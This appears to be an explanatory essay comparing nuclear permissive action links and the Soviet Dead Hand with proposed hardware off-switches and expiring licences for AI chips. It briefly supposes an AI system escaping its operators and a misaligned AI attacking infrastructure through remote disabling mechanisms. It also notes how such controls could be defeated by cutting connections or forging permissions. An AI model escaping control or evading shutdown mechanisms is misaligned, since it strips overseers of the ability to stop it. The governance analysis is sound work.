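# Permissive action links and the Soviet Dead Hand: two nuclear control designs and what they teach about shutting down AI hardware

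## What nuclear use control is, and why AI shutdown proposals borrow from it

Nuclear use control means the devices and procedures that control who can make a nuclear weapon work, and when. The United States and the Soviet Union both needed it because a nuclear weapon has to work whenever the country's leaders order its use, even if an attack is already under way. It must not work at any other time, whether the cause is a plane crash, a thief or an officer acting alone. The US Department of Energy's *Use Control* officially defines use control as whatever allows "timely authorized use" of a nuclear explosive while "precluding or delaying" an unauthorized detonation.

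Insiders in the American weapons programme call this the "always/never rule", according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons. The political scientist Scott Sagan preferred "always/never dilemma", and credited the phrase to Peter Feaver. Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces the passage from *The Limits of Safety* (1993) in which Sagan argued that politicians had asked the military commands "to do the impossible". The forces had to be ready at all times and able to strike back after a catastrophic attack, without ever having a serious accident or an unauthorized use. Sagan concluded that the commands had done worse than people knew at the time, but better than anyone should have expected.

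It is a dilemma because steps that serve one aim tend to damage the other. Arceneaux (2023) gives two examples in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*. A government that fears losing contact with its forces can give lower-level commanders, in advance, the ability to fire. This shortens the response to an attack, but it removes layers of authorization and makes an unwanted launch more likely. A government that keeps tight central oversight of every step makes unwanted use harder, but it responds more slowly, and an enemy has a better chance of destroying its weapons or killing its leaders before it can respond.

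The same tension affects how the US military measures whether its crews can carry out a nuclear order in time. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2020 instruction from the command that runs US nuclear forces, which the government released under freedom of information law. The instruction requires the armed services to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid order and do everything needed to commit a weapon within the time limit. The clock runs from the sending of the message to the release of the weapon. It includes the time crews spend unlocking the weapon, so a lock meant to prevent unauthorized use ("never") leaves them less time to carry out a valid order ("always").

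Hayes also found that the instruction excludes this probability from its figure for weapon reliability, and concluded that outsiders cannot quantify "always" as a whole. For "never", a published Department of Defense requirement limits the chance of a premature nuclear detonation in normal conditions to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. That limit applies only before the weapon has received its enabling signals, so it doesn't measure the risk once the wrong person can send them.

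### Positive and negative control, fail-safe and fail-deadly

Specialists have a name for each half of the problem. *Positive control* is the assurance that a weapon is always usable when properly ordered. *Negative control* is the assurance that nobody ever uses it without proper authority. A fire extinguisher hangs unlocked on the wall because somebody may need it at once, and the owner of the building puts up with the occasional prankster. That is a choice for positive control. A hospital that keeps its morphine in a locked cabinet has chosen negative control, and a nurse will sometimes lose a minute looking for the key. (The Department of Defense also uses "positive control" more loosely, for having a weapon securely in one's custody. Hayes uses the narrower sense.)

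A second pair of terms describes what a system does when something breaks or communication with commanders is lost. A *fail-safe* design goes into its harmless state. On many trains, for example, the driver has to keep a pedal pressed down, and the brakes go on if the driver collapses and releases it. Which state counts as harmless depends on what the designer most wants to prevent. An electric door lock that opens when the power fails is fail-safe in a building where people may need to escape a fire, but a burglar could open the same lock on a bank vault by cutting the power.

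*Fail-deadly* is the military term for a design in which the loss of command leads to retaliation instead of preventing it. A burglar alarm that sounds when an intruder cuts its wire works in a similar way. The design is meant to deter an enemy by ensuring that they gain nothing from cutting communications or killing commanders.

Narang (2019) argues in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications) that states favouring negative control build forces that fail safe when no order comes from the centre, while states favouring positive control build forces that fail deadly. China, as far as open sources show, seems willing to risk its force failing safe. Pakistan expects to face a larger Indian army and may not be able to keep its communications working in a war, so at least its short-range missile batteries may have to fail deadly.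 Narang also describes a force that does not launch when its leaders are cut off as one that "fails impotent", an outcome that a safety engineer would welcome but a general would not.

Narang argues more broadly that no state picks one side for good. Every nuclear power at some point gives the people who hold its weapons the ability to fire them, but states differ in whether they do so in peacetime, early in a crisis or deep into a war.

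The two designs that writers on AI cite most often sit at opposite ends of this range. A *permissive action link*, or PAL, is a coded lock in or on a nuclear weapon that blocks arming or launch until someone enters the right code. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) calls it a cryptographic combination lock and lists the people it is meant to stop: enemy countries, terrorists, rogue or pressured American troops, and America's own allies, who were the original reason for it. Narang treats it as the best-known device for negative control but cautions that it was only ever expected to delay an unauthorized user.

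*Perimetr*, nicknamed the Dead Hand, is a backup launch system that the Soviet Union put into service in 1985 and that Russia has kept. It is meant to get a launch order to the missiles after a nuclear strike has killed the leaders who would normally give one.

The United States and Russia each wanted both kinds of assurance and mixed them. Russia also has PALs, though Arceneaux expects that it would take them off early in a crisis. Narang points out that the crews of American missile submarines during the Cold War could fire even after losing contact with the national leadership.

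### Stopping AI chips

An AI accelerator is a chip that does a very large number of simple calculations at the same time. Such calculations make up most of the work of training an AI model (adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well on data) and of running it afterwards. The Nvidia H100, for example, has 80 billion transistors. Developers of the most capable models connect thousands of accelerators in a data centre and use them as one machine.

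In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that AI hardware is an unusually good place for governments to intervene. Anyone can copy a dataset, an algorithm or a trained model, but chips are physical objects, and only a few companies can make the advanced ones. Large clusters are also hard to hide because they use so much electricity. They expect hardware controls to become less effective over time at restricting any fixed level of AI ability, because reaching the same performance takes less computation each year.

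Governments might want to stop large numbers of chips at once in several situations. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes two emergencies: an AI system that has escaped its operators' control and is running in a data centre, and a criminal or hostile group using AI for a large cyberattack. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) describes a slower case, in which a leading laboratory discovers that a common way of building AI produces systems that seek power and can develop biological weapons. Governments would then want everyone to stop using that method, including people with stolen or smuggled chips.

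In the simplest version of either emergency, nobody needs a special chip, because an official who can enter the data centre can turn off the power. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* treats that situation as relatively easy in technical terms. Copies of the system that have spread to home computers or a network of hijacked machines are much harder to deal with, and a switch inside data-centre chips would not affect them. The case for building a control into the chip is therefore strongest when the hardware is powerful and the authorities either don't know where it is or can't get in.

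Such a control has two basic designs. A *kill signal* is a message that stops hardware when it arrives, and the hardware keeps running without it. A *dead-man switch* acts when an expected signal stops arriving, as the train driver's pedal does.

Whether chips use a kill signal or a dead-man switch determines who benefits from cutting their network connection. Someone who wants to keep running chips against orders can defeat a kill signal by unplugging the network cable. Unplugging the cable doesn't defeat a dead-man switch, because the chips stop when they are isolated, so this person would have to forge the permission or disable the circuit that checks it. Someone who wants to sabotage other people's chips has to forge a message if the chips use a kill signal, but only has to block one if they use a dead-man switch.

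Petrie chooses the dead-man switch because no "off" message can reliably reach chips that are shielded, offline and in an unknown place. In Petrie's design, the expected signal is an *expiring licence*, a signed permission that lets a chip run for a limited time or amount of work. The chip then stops unless someone renews the licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares such licences to temporary passwords.

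Very little of this exists yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the options, rates one method, having cloud companies suspend a customer's account, as deployable now. It describes enforcement inside the chip as largely theoretical.

Whether a dead-man switch is fail-safe or fail-deadly depends on what it does when the signal stops. The train's switch applies the brakes, while Perimetr sets off a chain of steps that can end in a missile launch. A chip with an expired licence just stops calculating, much as the train stops, and shutdown proposals generally assume that a stopped chip is harmless. As with the door lock, the stopped state may not be safe. Sastry and colleagues warn that hostile people, or even a misaligned AI system (one whose aims conflict with those of its makers), could use a remote disabling mechanism to attack computing infrastructure, causing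 large financial losses and in some cases endangering lives.

### Where the comparison comes from

In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues drew a parallel with nuclear weapons in a part of their paper about preventing risky training runs. They proposed that several parties, such as government regulators, independent auditors or an international body, share control over a metaphorical "start switch" that would otherwise belong to the developer alone. Each party would hold a cryptographic key, and the chips would begin a job only once all of them had signed it. Sastry and colleagues called the idea speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. To show that it was less drastic than it sounded, they cited PALs as a precedent, describing them as systems that need several authorized people to unlock a weapon.

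That description is slightly inaccurate. The Department of Defense defines a PAL as a device that prevents arming or launch until someone inserts a prescribed code, which does not have to involve more than one person. The handbook separately covers the "two-person rule", under which nobody may have access to a nuclear weapon without a second qualified person present. Sastry and colleagues made the comparison to illustrate shared authority, but in the nuclear case much of that comes from the procedures around the lock. They also used the PAL as a model for starting a computation. Their separate proposal for shutting chips down remotely does not use the nuclear parallel.

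They also saw problems with the scheme. Requiring many signatures makes it harder for a reckless developer to go ahead alone, but it also gives a lot of power to every party with a veto. Those parties can't judge a training run without learning details that the developer may have good reason to keep secret.

The Soviet system entered the discussion less formally, through a post on an online AI safety forum. The post urged researchers to take "dead-switches" seriously, meaning devices that would cut off an AI system's power or access unless a person kept resetting them. It gave the Dead Hand as the famous example and, in the same passage, called the device a fail-safe. Both mechanisms respond to silence, but the Dead Hand is the standard example of a fail-deadly system, while the proposed device would fail safe. One reader replied by citing the mad general in *Dr. Strangelove*, who has legitimate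 access to the codes.

AI writers also use a second nuclear comparison, which is easy to confuse with this one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) imagines governments treating advanced AI chips like fissile material, the uranium or plutonium from which a bomb gets its energy, and Sastry and colleagues devote an appendix to comparing computing power with uranium. That comparison is mainly about who can obtain the material, while the comparison with PALs and Perimetr is about who can make a device work once somebody has it. *Superintelligence Strategy* also addresses this second issue, noting that chips, unlike raw materials, are designed by people, so engineers can make them lock when someone tampers with them or require periodic authorization to run. The open question is how much of what nuclear designers learned about authorization, tampering and unintended triggering applies to AI chips.

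## How a permissive action link keeps a weapon locked

### Allied pilots and American bombs

In the 1950s the United States feared a Soviet armoured invasion of Western Europe. As Bellovin explains, keeping enough American troops there to stop one was politically impossible, so the United States relied on nuclear weapons and put some on the aircraft and missiles of its NATO allies. Under American law, only the President could authorize their use, and American soldiers were supposed to keep custody of every bomb until he did.

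A congressional team inspected how custody worked in practice. On runways in Germany and Turkey, it found aircraft ready to take off at the first warning, with a foreign pilot in the cockpit and fully operational American nuclear weapons on board. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry on the tarmac with a carbine. When someone asked the sentry at the German airfield how he would stop a pilot who suddenly decided to take off, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory on the team, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

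The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the weapons programme for Congress, had long regarded this kind of custody as "fictional" and doubted that it was legal. Agnew made the case for a lock in a memo of January 1961, with an appendix describing a prototype. After reading the committee's report, President Kennedy stopped sending more nuclear weapons to the allies. When his administration wanted to start again, one condition was that locks get top priority, beginning with the Jupiter missiles. (The host countries controlled these missiles and the United States controlled their warheads.)

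Some in Washington doubted that a lock was necessary, or that it would be enough. OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, which reprints part of a National Security Archive briefing book, summarizes the dispute in mid-1961. Marvin Stern, a research official at the Defense Department, proposed mechanical or electronic "interlocks". A mechanical interlock could prevent unauthorized use but would not stop a field commander from firing too early. Preventing both would take an electronic interlock, which was still years away.

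John Pender of the State Department objected that neither kind would stop anyone from seizing a weapon, but conceded that a lock would probably remove the main reason for seizing it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted no changes. Their paper gave Pender the uneasy feeling that units in the field would fire "when and how they see fit", without waiting for the President.

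Kennedy made his decision on 6 June 1962 in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), or NSAM 160. It was accompanied by a memo of 29 May from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, which listed four purposes a lock might serve: guarding against a single psychotic person, meeting the legal and political requirements of American control, keeping American or allied forces from using weapons without authority during a crisis or battle, and making a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it. Wiesner thought existing measures met the first aim at least partly. The last could not be met until engineers could make a weapon destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

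Bellovin's history suggests that the United States invented PALs mainly out of concern about its allies, rather than, as many people believe, to restrain rogue American officers like the general in *Dr. Strangelove* who launches a war on his own. Officials did worry about Americans too. Bellovin quotes a general who had served under Thomas Power, the head of the US bomber force, and had feared that Power "was not stable" and could launch that force. But the order in which the government proposed to fit the locks also points to allies as the main concern. The narrowest of Wiesner's options covered only the Jupiters in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft on alert, and none of his options covered the bombers and long-range missiles that Power commanded from the United States.

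Wiesner gave Kennedy five options, each covering more weapons than the last. The first would cost $2.9 million and could be ready by June 1963. The second extended the locks to all weapons assigned to allied forces except those on British aircraft and missiles based in Britain, and the third included those as well. The fourth added most of the weapons that American forces held for NATO. The fifth added American weapons based in Britain and the bombs for naval attack aircraft on carriers in European waters. It would cost $23.4 million and take until August 1964. Kennedy chose the fifth and also ordered urgent research into more advanced locks.

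The American military opposed the locks, according to Bellovin. Officers resented the suggestion that they couldn't be trusted, and they feared that a lock might keep a weapon from working when they needed it. The engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that developed the locks, had first called them "Prescribed Action Links" (Bellovin has "Prohibited"), but the name became "Permissive" as a concession, because it sounded less restrictive. The generals came to accept the locks because they could then move weapons close to the front without worrying that Soviet troops would capture and use them.

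### What happens when someone enters the code

The appendix to Agnew's memo is the clearest public description of how a PAL works. It describes a 1961 prototype, so it is a guide to the principle and not to the locks on present-day weapons.

The explosion of a nuclear weapon starts with ordinary high explosive, which squeezes the nuclear material in the core. The detonators that set off this explosive need a sudden burst of high-voltage electricity, which a battery can't supply directly. The weapon first has to raise the battery's voltage and store the energy in a bank of capacitors, much as a camera flash charges before it can fire. This charging happens while the weapon is being armed, and the detonators can't fire without it.

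The prototype had two parts, joined by a cable. One was a connector that the crew could reach, for example on the warhead's protective cover or near an access door. The other was a small decoder placed in a hard-to-reach part of the weapon.

While the weapon is locked, a switch inside the decoder holds the arming circuits open. In some weapons this breaks the input to the converter that raises the voltage, and in others it breaks the circuit of a high-voltage safety switch. Either way, the capacitors stay uncharged. A crew member enters the code at the connector, and the signal runs down the cable to the decoder. The decoder's switch closes and completes the circuits if the code is right, and stays open otherwise.

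Entering the correct code only makes it possible to arm the weapon, which is why the link is called "permissive". The crew still has to arm it, and sensors inside the weapon must detect the acceleration or free fall of a real flight before it can explode.

Putting the break this early in the chain makes sense. Older bombs had many detonators (the Mark 5 had 92), and a lock between the capacitors and the detonators would have needed a switch for each one. It would also have let someone without the code charge the capacitors and leave the bomb armed, which is dangerous even if the bomb can't fire.

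The prototype resisted tampering only because its decoder was hard to reach. To wire around it, someone would have had to take the bomb apart and reassemble it. Later designs added protective skins and ways for a weapon to disable itself.

In the Agnew memo's design, the code's holders could reset it, but they also had to decide who would know it, because the hardware could not determine that. Wiesner pointed out to Kennedy that commanders at any level could hold the code and, if circumstances required it, could even give it to the American officer guarding the weapons. The weapons would then be as ready to fire as they had been before the lock was fitted, and just as dependent on that officer.

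### From combination locks to twelve digits

The programme Kennedy approved used two kinds of lock from the start. Bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get electromechanical locks, which open on receiving a preset number. Some bombs were hard to refit, so as a stopgap they would get a mechanical combination lock that covered the socket for the plug needed to arm the bomb. Crews would keep the plugs in safes that could destroy their contents, and for short-range missiles and the 8-inch artillery shell the safe was the main protection. Wiesner had no hardware to offer for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear missile that was likely to be deployed far forward and was so small that a lock was difficult to fit.

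Later PALs carry letters. Two public lists give most of what outsiders know about them. One is a declassified government document, *Categories of DOE designed PAL systems*. Its catalogue entry dates it to 1975, which is doubtful because the Department of Energy (DOE) did not exist until 1977. The other is a table in Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997). The combined picture, with some details from other open literature, looks like this:

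| Type | Code | How it works | Weapons on the declassified list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | Three, four or five digits, depending on the source and model | Covers a socket or blocks access to parts needed for arming | Demolition charges, older artillery shells, Honest John and Nike Hercules missiles |
| Category A | One code of four digits (five in some accounts) | Crew plugs a portable device into the weapon | Pershing missile |
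| Category B | One code of four digits | Crew can operate it from the cockpit, relock it and change the code; later models limit wrong tries | Several aircraft bombs, Walleye glide bomb |
| Category C | One code of six digits | Limits wrong tries | None |
| Category D | Six codes of six digits each | Limits wrong tries; any of the six codes unlocks the weapon | Later B61 bombs, Lance missile, newer artillery shells |
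| Category F | Several codes of twelve digits each | Limits wrong tries; at least partly electronic | None |

Sources disagree on the number of digits in the locks, but the conflict is probably minor because each figure could be true of a different model. The first mechanical locks had three digits, and later ones had four so that two people could each know half of the combination. The declassified list gives five. Category C is more doubtful. Most accounts leave it out, and it may be only a late version of Category B. Nuclear Weapon Archive gives the range of designations as A to F, but its table has no E.

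Nuclear Weapon Archive also states that arming a weapon always takes two different codes, entered at the same time or nearly so, so that no one person can do it alone. The official definition doesn't require a second person, but splitting a single code between two people would have the same effect.

Category D brought the biggest change in what commanders could do with the codes. If each weapon has only one code, a commander who wants to release a particular group must send a separate code for each weapon or assign the same code to the whole group. A weapon with six codes can belong to several groups at once. If a Lance warhead in Germany shared one code with the rest of its battalion's warheads and another with every Lance warhead in Europe, headquarters could unlock either group with one short message and leave all other weapons locked. Bellovin notes that PALs also respond to codes that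 don't unlock anything, such as those for testing a weapon, relocking it or changing its keys. Some have a training code, which gives a realistic response in an exercise but leaves the weapon locked.

### The odds of guessing

If a thief tries to open a PAL by guessing different codes at random, the chance of success is roughly the number of tries multiplied by the number of codes that work, divided by the number of possible codes. The real limit on wrong tries is not public, so the limit of ten used here is an assumption.

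A four-digit lock has 10,000 possible codes, so if only one is right, ten tries succeed about 1 time in 1,000. A Category D lock has a million possible codes, but six of them work, so ten tries succeed about 1 time in 17,000. Having six working codes makes the lock six times easier to guess than a six-digit lock with one. With a single twelve-digit code, ten tries succeed about 1 time in 100 billion. Category F locks accept several codes, which would improve a thief's chances by the same factor but still leave them negligible. Doubling the number of tries doubles each of these probabilities.

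Much of the protection in locks with shorter codes comes from the limit on tries. The published table lists no such limit for Category A. A thief who could enter one code every ten seconds would get through all 10,000 in about 28 hours. At the same speed and without a limit, opening the six-digit lock with six valid codes would take about two and a half weeks on average. Trying every twelve-digit code would take more than 300,000 years.

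The odds also look worse for a whole stockpile than for one weapon. If someone captured a hundred weapons with four-digit codes and had ten tries at each, the chance of opening at least one would be close to 1 in 10.

All of this assumes that whoever sets the codes picks them at random, but the Air Force reportedly used eight zeros for its Minuteman missiles for years. It also assumes that a thief would try to guess the code. The designers knew from the beginning that a capable thief would be more likely to bypass the lock, as a car thief hotwires the ignition instead of trying keys.

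### Two codes with different jobs

The digits that open a PAL are an *unlock code*, which makes the weapon able to respond. A separate *authorization message* proves to the people who receive an order that it comes from the President or someone entitled to act for the President. Films tend to merge the two into a single "nuclear code" that the President carries.

Bellovin explains that the codes on the card the President carries identify the President and authorize an order, but don't unlock any weapon. The same is true of the codes in the "football", the briefcase that travels with the President. Air force bases hold the unlock codes in encrypted form. More people have access to the unlock codes than to the authorization codes, but the officers in charge of individual weapons do not.

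Admiral Gerald Miller described the authorization side to Congress in 1976. Asked how the officers at the end of the chain could know that an order came from the President and not from an impostor, he said that an authentication accompanies the order at every step down the line, "almost to the weapon itself".

The difference between an order and an unlock code matters when a crew receives only one of them. A crew with a genuine order but no code is required to fire but can't. If the crew has the code but no order, the PAL no longer prevents it from firing, because the device checks only the digits, not how the person entering them got them. Only the crew's training and the other people present can then prevent an unauthorized firing, unless there is a second lock further along.

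American strategic forces have a second lock in the missile or aircraft that carries the warhead, which the Department of Defense calls "system coded control". Crews of land-based missiles, missile submarines and heavy bombers need a code from outside, sent with the order, before they can launch or release a weapon. When B-1 bombers stood on nuclear alert, ground crews unlocked the PALs in the weapons before take-off, but the aircrew still couldn't use the weapons until an authorization code arrived by radio. In this arrangement, the PAL protected the weapon on the ground. War on the Rocks' *When the World's at Stake* similarly describes PALs as one of the first barriers, intended for warheads in transit and storage.

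### Why a PAL is not a safety device

People also confuse PALs, which are meant to keep a thief from setting off a weapon, with the devices that keep it from exploding in an accident. Both can hold a circuit open until the right signal arrives, and Stern's interlocks of 1961 were meant to serve both purposes.

Modern American weapons contain switches that close only when they receive a particular pattern of electrical pulses, called the "unique signal". Engineers chose the pattern because a fire, a crash or a bolt of lightning is extremely unlikely to produce it. Bellovin describes a signal 24 binary digits long, which allows about 17 million patterns. If a single digit is wrong, the switch locks up.

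The unique signal's pattern is unclassified because it is meant to block accidental inputs, such as lightning. Anyone who read the manual could enter it correctly on the first attempt, so Bellovin calls the unique signal a safety system and not a security system. A PAL, by contrast, depends on keeping its code secret, and the four-digit code of an early PAL would protect poorly against random electrical noise.

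The US government also separates safety from use control in its rules. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) assigns explosive safety to one order and use control to another, so a weapon can meet every safety requirement without having a PAL.

### Slow deployment, and none at sea

Kennedy's programme had an official target date of August 1964, and a memorandum of 22 March 1963 gave it the highest national priority. The government was less hurried about weapons at home, and the Defense Department's *Permissive Link for Minuteman* (1963) put off the decision on links for long-range missiles in American silos until a feasibility report was ready.

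The Cuban Missile Crisis began four months after NSAM 160. Some weapons had PALs by then, but the Jupiter missiles in Turkey, which had been first in line to get them, did not. On Kennedy's instructions, the Joint Chiefs ordered the American commander in Turkey to destroy the missiles if he could not otherwise prevent a launch without the President's explicit permission.

In 1974, twelve years after Kennedy's order, an armed conflict broke out between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey. During the conflict, the Secretary of Defense learned that many of the short-range nuclear weapons in the area still had no PALs, and that some local commanders wanted to get hold of the weapons. The United States took two more years to finish fitting the locks, and put use controls on its strategic bombers and missiles at about the same time.

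The programme counted as finished once every weapon in it had some kind of lock. In 1981, mechanical combination locks still guarded about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe. Wiesner had recommended such locks in 1962, but only until something better was available.

The Navy mostly stayed out of the programme, and its weapons at sea had no working PALs. They had less need for locks because an enemy is unlikely to capture a warship with its weapons intact, and no foreign crew has custody of them. Radio contact with a submerged submarine is also slow and unreliable, so a crew that had to wait for an unlock code might never receive it. By leaving out the locks, the Navy gave up some negative control to protect positive control.

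Submarine crews relied on procedures instead of a lock. A launch required several keys, announcements over the public address system and the participation of most of the people on board, which made a secret launch by a few officers very difficult. Some naval weapons, such as nuclear depth charges, did have PALs, which crews activated when they brought the weapons ashore, where the risk of theft was higher. By 1997 the Navy had also added a use control system to its missile submarines, according to Bellovin. What happened to the carrier bombs in Kennedy's order is less clear, because general accounts describe Navy weapons at sea as having no PALs.

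### What is on record, and what is guesswork

Recent official documents add little about the device. The newest is the Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), an order that took effect on 5 August 2026 and replaced a 2024 version. It does not specify code lengths or limits on wrong tries. It mentions PALs only in the title of a technical manual on handling codes for weapons that have them, which confirms that such weapons are still in service.

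The order is more informative about the department's current concerns. Alongside deliberate unauthorized use, it defines "denial of authorized use" as any unauthorized act that would stop a weapon from working when the President orders its use. Sabotaging a PAL so that it stayed locked would be one example. Contractors must also guard against components from suppliers that contain something malicious that could override the controls.

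The fullest official description of the device is still in the Department of Defense's 2020 handbook. Besides the basic definition, it includes the detail that most modern PALs contain a "multiple-code coded switch", which is consistent with the older lists' entries for Categories D and F. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), a primer published in May 2026, still takes its definitions from that handbook.

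Beyond this, nearly all public information about the inside of a modern PAL is inference, much of it Bellovin's. He is a computer security researcher who has never held a security clearance, and he carefully labels his guesses. He thinks early PALs most likely used rotors like those in Second World War cipher machines. Only the right code would turn all the rotors to the positions that completed the high-voltage path to the detonators. The Agnew memo supports the general idea of cutting off the high voltage, but it puts the break earlier, before the capacitors charge.

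For newer PALs, Bellovin considers whether the code might be a key that decrypts something the weapon needs in order to explode. He doubts the popular idea that the weapon stores its detonators' firing times in encrypted form, so that a thief who bypassed the lock still wouldn't know when to fire each one. The explosive has to squeeze the core evenly, which leaves little freedom to vary the timing, and modern weapons fire at only two points. He finds it more plausible that a microprocessor in the latest PALs decrypts signals or parts of its own program, but he has no direct evidence for that either. In 2004 he concluded that he still didn't know "anything definite" about how PALs work.

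He had started looking because a retired chief cryptographer of the National Security Agency (NSA) had said publicly that NSAM 160 led the agency to invent public-key cryptography in the 1960s, about a decade before academics published it. Public-key cryptography uses a pair of keys, one of which can be secret while the other is open to everyone. This makes digital signatures possible, since anyone can check a message against the open key but only the holder of the secret key could have signed it.

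Bellovin and a colleague got the memorandum declassified and found nothing in it about the subject. His best guess is that the need to prove where an arming code came from might have led the NSA to digital signatures. He doubts that PALs themselves use them, because six or twelve digits are far too short for any known public-key system. Signed orders would also be impractical on the slowest radio link to submarines. It carries about one bit a minute, so a common modern 512-bit signature would take more than eight hours to arrive. Engineers built a prototype PAL with public-key cryptography in the late 1980s, but the United States did not deploy it.

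## How Perimetr could launch missiles after the leadership was gone

### The fear of decapitation

If missiles can fire only after a country's leaders release them, an enemy may be able to prevent a launch by killing the leaders first, which strategists call a decapitation strike. The US Navy avoided a version of this problem by leaving PALs off its weapons at sea. The Soviet Union relied mainly on land-based missiles under tight central control, and in the 1970s its planners began work on a backup way to send a launch order. In *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*, the exiled Russian businessman Mikhail Khodorkovsky (2026) relays a political explanation from the nonproliferation expert Jeffrey Lewis, who says the leaders of such a hierarchical state had always feared that everything below them would collapse if they died.

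Soviet war plans increased the danger because they called for absorbing an attack before answering it. In 2019 Pavel Podvig's blog *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* published notes by Gennady Khromov, an official who had worked on Soviet strategic weapons since the 1960s. According to Khromov, the Soviet Union would wait for nuclear explosions on its own territory before launching. It never relied on "launch on warning", which means firing as soon as radars and satellites report incoming missiles. From the early 1970s, he wrote, the main plan was to ride out the attack and retaliate with the weapons that survived.

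According to Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, the Soviet Union could not count on checking an alarm against a second type of sensor, so designers couldn't assume that the leaders would have time to decide before the first warheads landed. They had to build a command system that would still work afterwards, with reserve command posts and several separate ways to send an order, including Perimetr.

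*Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) explains how events in the early 1980s made the problem more urgent. Moscow saw President Reagan's planned missile defence as a shield against the few Soviet missiles that would survive an American first strike. In December 1983 the United States installed accurate Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet planners assumed they would have only 10 to 15 minutes between detecting an attack and the first impact. Thompson concludes from Reagan's diaries and letters that the president was not planning a first strike. But the fear of one was older than his presidency. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* reports that Soviet military experts' strategic models all assumed NATO would strike first.

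### From activation to launch

The Russian government has never published a description of how Perimetr works. Most public knowledge of it comes from former Soviet officers and the researchers who interviewed them, and these accounts disagree on some points.

The high command has to switch Perimetr on. Thompson describes it as half dormant until a senior official activates it in a crisis. *Is the Dead Hand back?* (Podvig, 2026) describes a "preliminary command" that the national leadership would normally issue only after the early-warning system had detected an attack. This command makes it possible to transmit a launch order. It also lets reserve command centres give that order themselves, but only under certain conditions.

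One condition is a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. According to Thompson, a network of sensors detects one by measuring ground tremors, radiation and air pressure. Whether these sensors were ever part of Perimetr is less certain. *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*, a post on a blog about the Russian military, notes that some people believe engineers considered including them but never did.

The other condition is the loss of contact with the leadership. If the sensors detect an explosion, the system checks whether any line to the General Staff's war room still works. A working line suggests that someone who can order a counterattack is alive, so the system shuts down if there are no further signs of attack for a period that Thompson thinks is between 15 minutes and an hour. If every line is dead, the authority to launch passes to the people on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing all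 the ranks normally in between.

Requiring both signs rules out some simple mistakes. If one missile hit a Soviet city by accident while Moscow could still communicate, the leaders would decide what to do. A cut cable without an explosion would not be enough for a launch. A bad enough accident might still produce both signs at once.

The person who then holds the authority could be a minister the government sent to the bunker during the crisis, or a 25-year-old officer fresh from military academy. One such bunker, Object 1335, lies inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. Its designers meant it to withstand a direct nuclear strike. Podvig reproduces, in translation, a poster on the history of the unit that runs the bunker. According to the poster, measurements in 1981 confirmed the rock's "radio transparency", and construction began the next year. The Soviet Union had other reserve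 command posts, some of them in aircraft.

If the bunker crew gives the order, command rockets take off, carrying radio transmitters instead of warheads. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) identifies the first type as a modified, silo-based UR-100 intercontinental missile. Later types used mobile launchers. According to *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), the rockets broadcast the launch order while flying for about 30 minutes on paths that cross all the missile fields of the former Soviet Union. The order can therefore arrive even if the attack has cut the cables and destroyed the ordinary transmitters.

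A silo missile that receives the broadcast launches automatically, even if its crew is dead. Podvig writes that later versions of the system also send the order to mobile missile regiments, submarines and bombers.

### The test of 13 November 1984

Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for American Minuteman missiles, was the first to describe the system in public. He reconstructed one of its tests from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials corroborated key details. On 13 November 1984, US intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles fired 40 minutes apart in what seemed to be an ordinary exercise.

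The test began in a simulated war room in Leningrad. The General Staff there sent what Blair calls a "fail deadly" message to a special radio station in the Moscow military district, which allowed the station to operate on its own. The station then sent a launch order to a communications rocket, a converted SS-20 missile, at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew automatically until it was within radio range of a group of SS-18 missiles in Kazakhstan. It relayed the order from space to one of them, which left its silo and headed for a test range on the Kamchatka peninsula, on the Pacific coast.

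The test is good evidence that a rocket could relay a launch order from a radio station to a silo, but much weaker evidence about the earlier steps. Moscow was not under attack, so the organizers must have either simulated the explosions and dead communication lines or skipped that stage, and Blair does not say which. The test also involved only one combat missile, whereas a real order would have had to reach a whole force during a nuclear war.

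The date of the test also helps sort out the conflicting dates for when Perimetr entered service. Khodorkovsky gives January 1985, two months after the test, and Thompson also gives 1985. Ryabikhin found 1986 on the Russian Defence Ministry's website. In a radio interview with Thompson that KPBS published, the host said the system was built in 1984. Some of these dates may refer to different milestones, such as a successful test and the start of regular duty.

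### A locked force with a conditional key

Blair reports that Perimetr also depended on unlock codes, which complicates describing it as the opposite of a PAL. The General Staff held these codes to keep lower ranks from launching missiles without authority, and the activating message contained one component of them. The radio station could not act on its own until it received that component. It could then put together a complete launch order, including the unlock codes, once its instruments had registered explosions and a break in communications.

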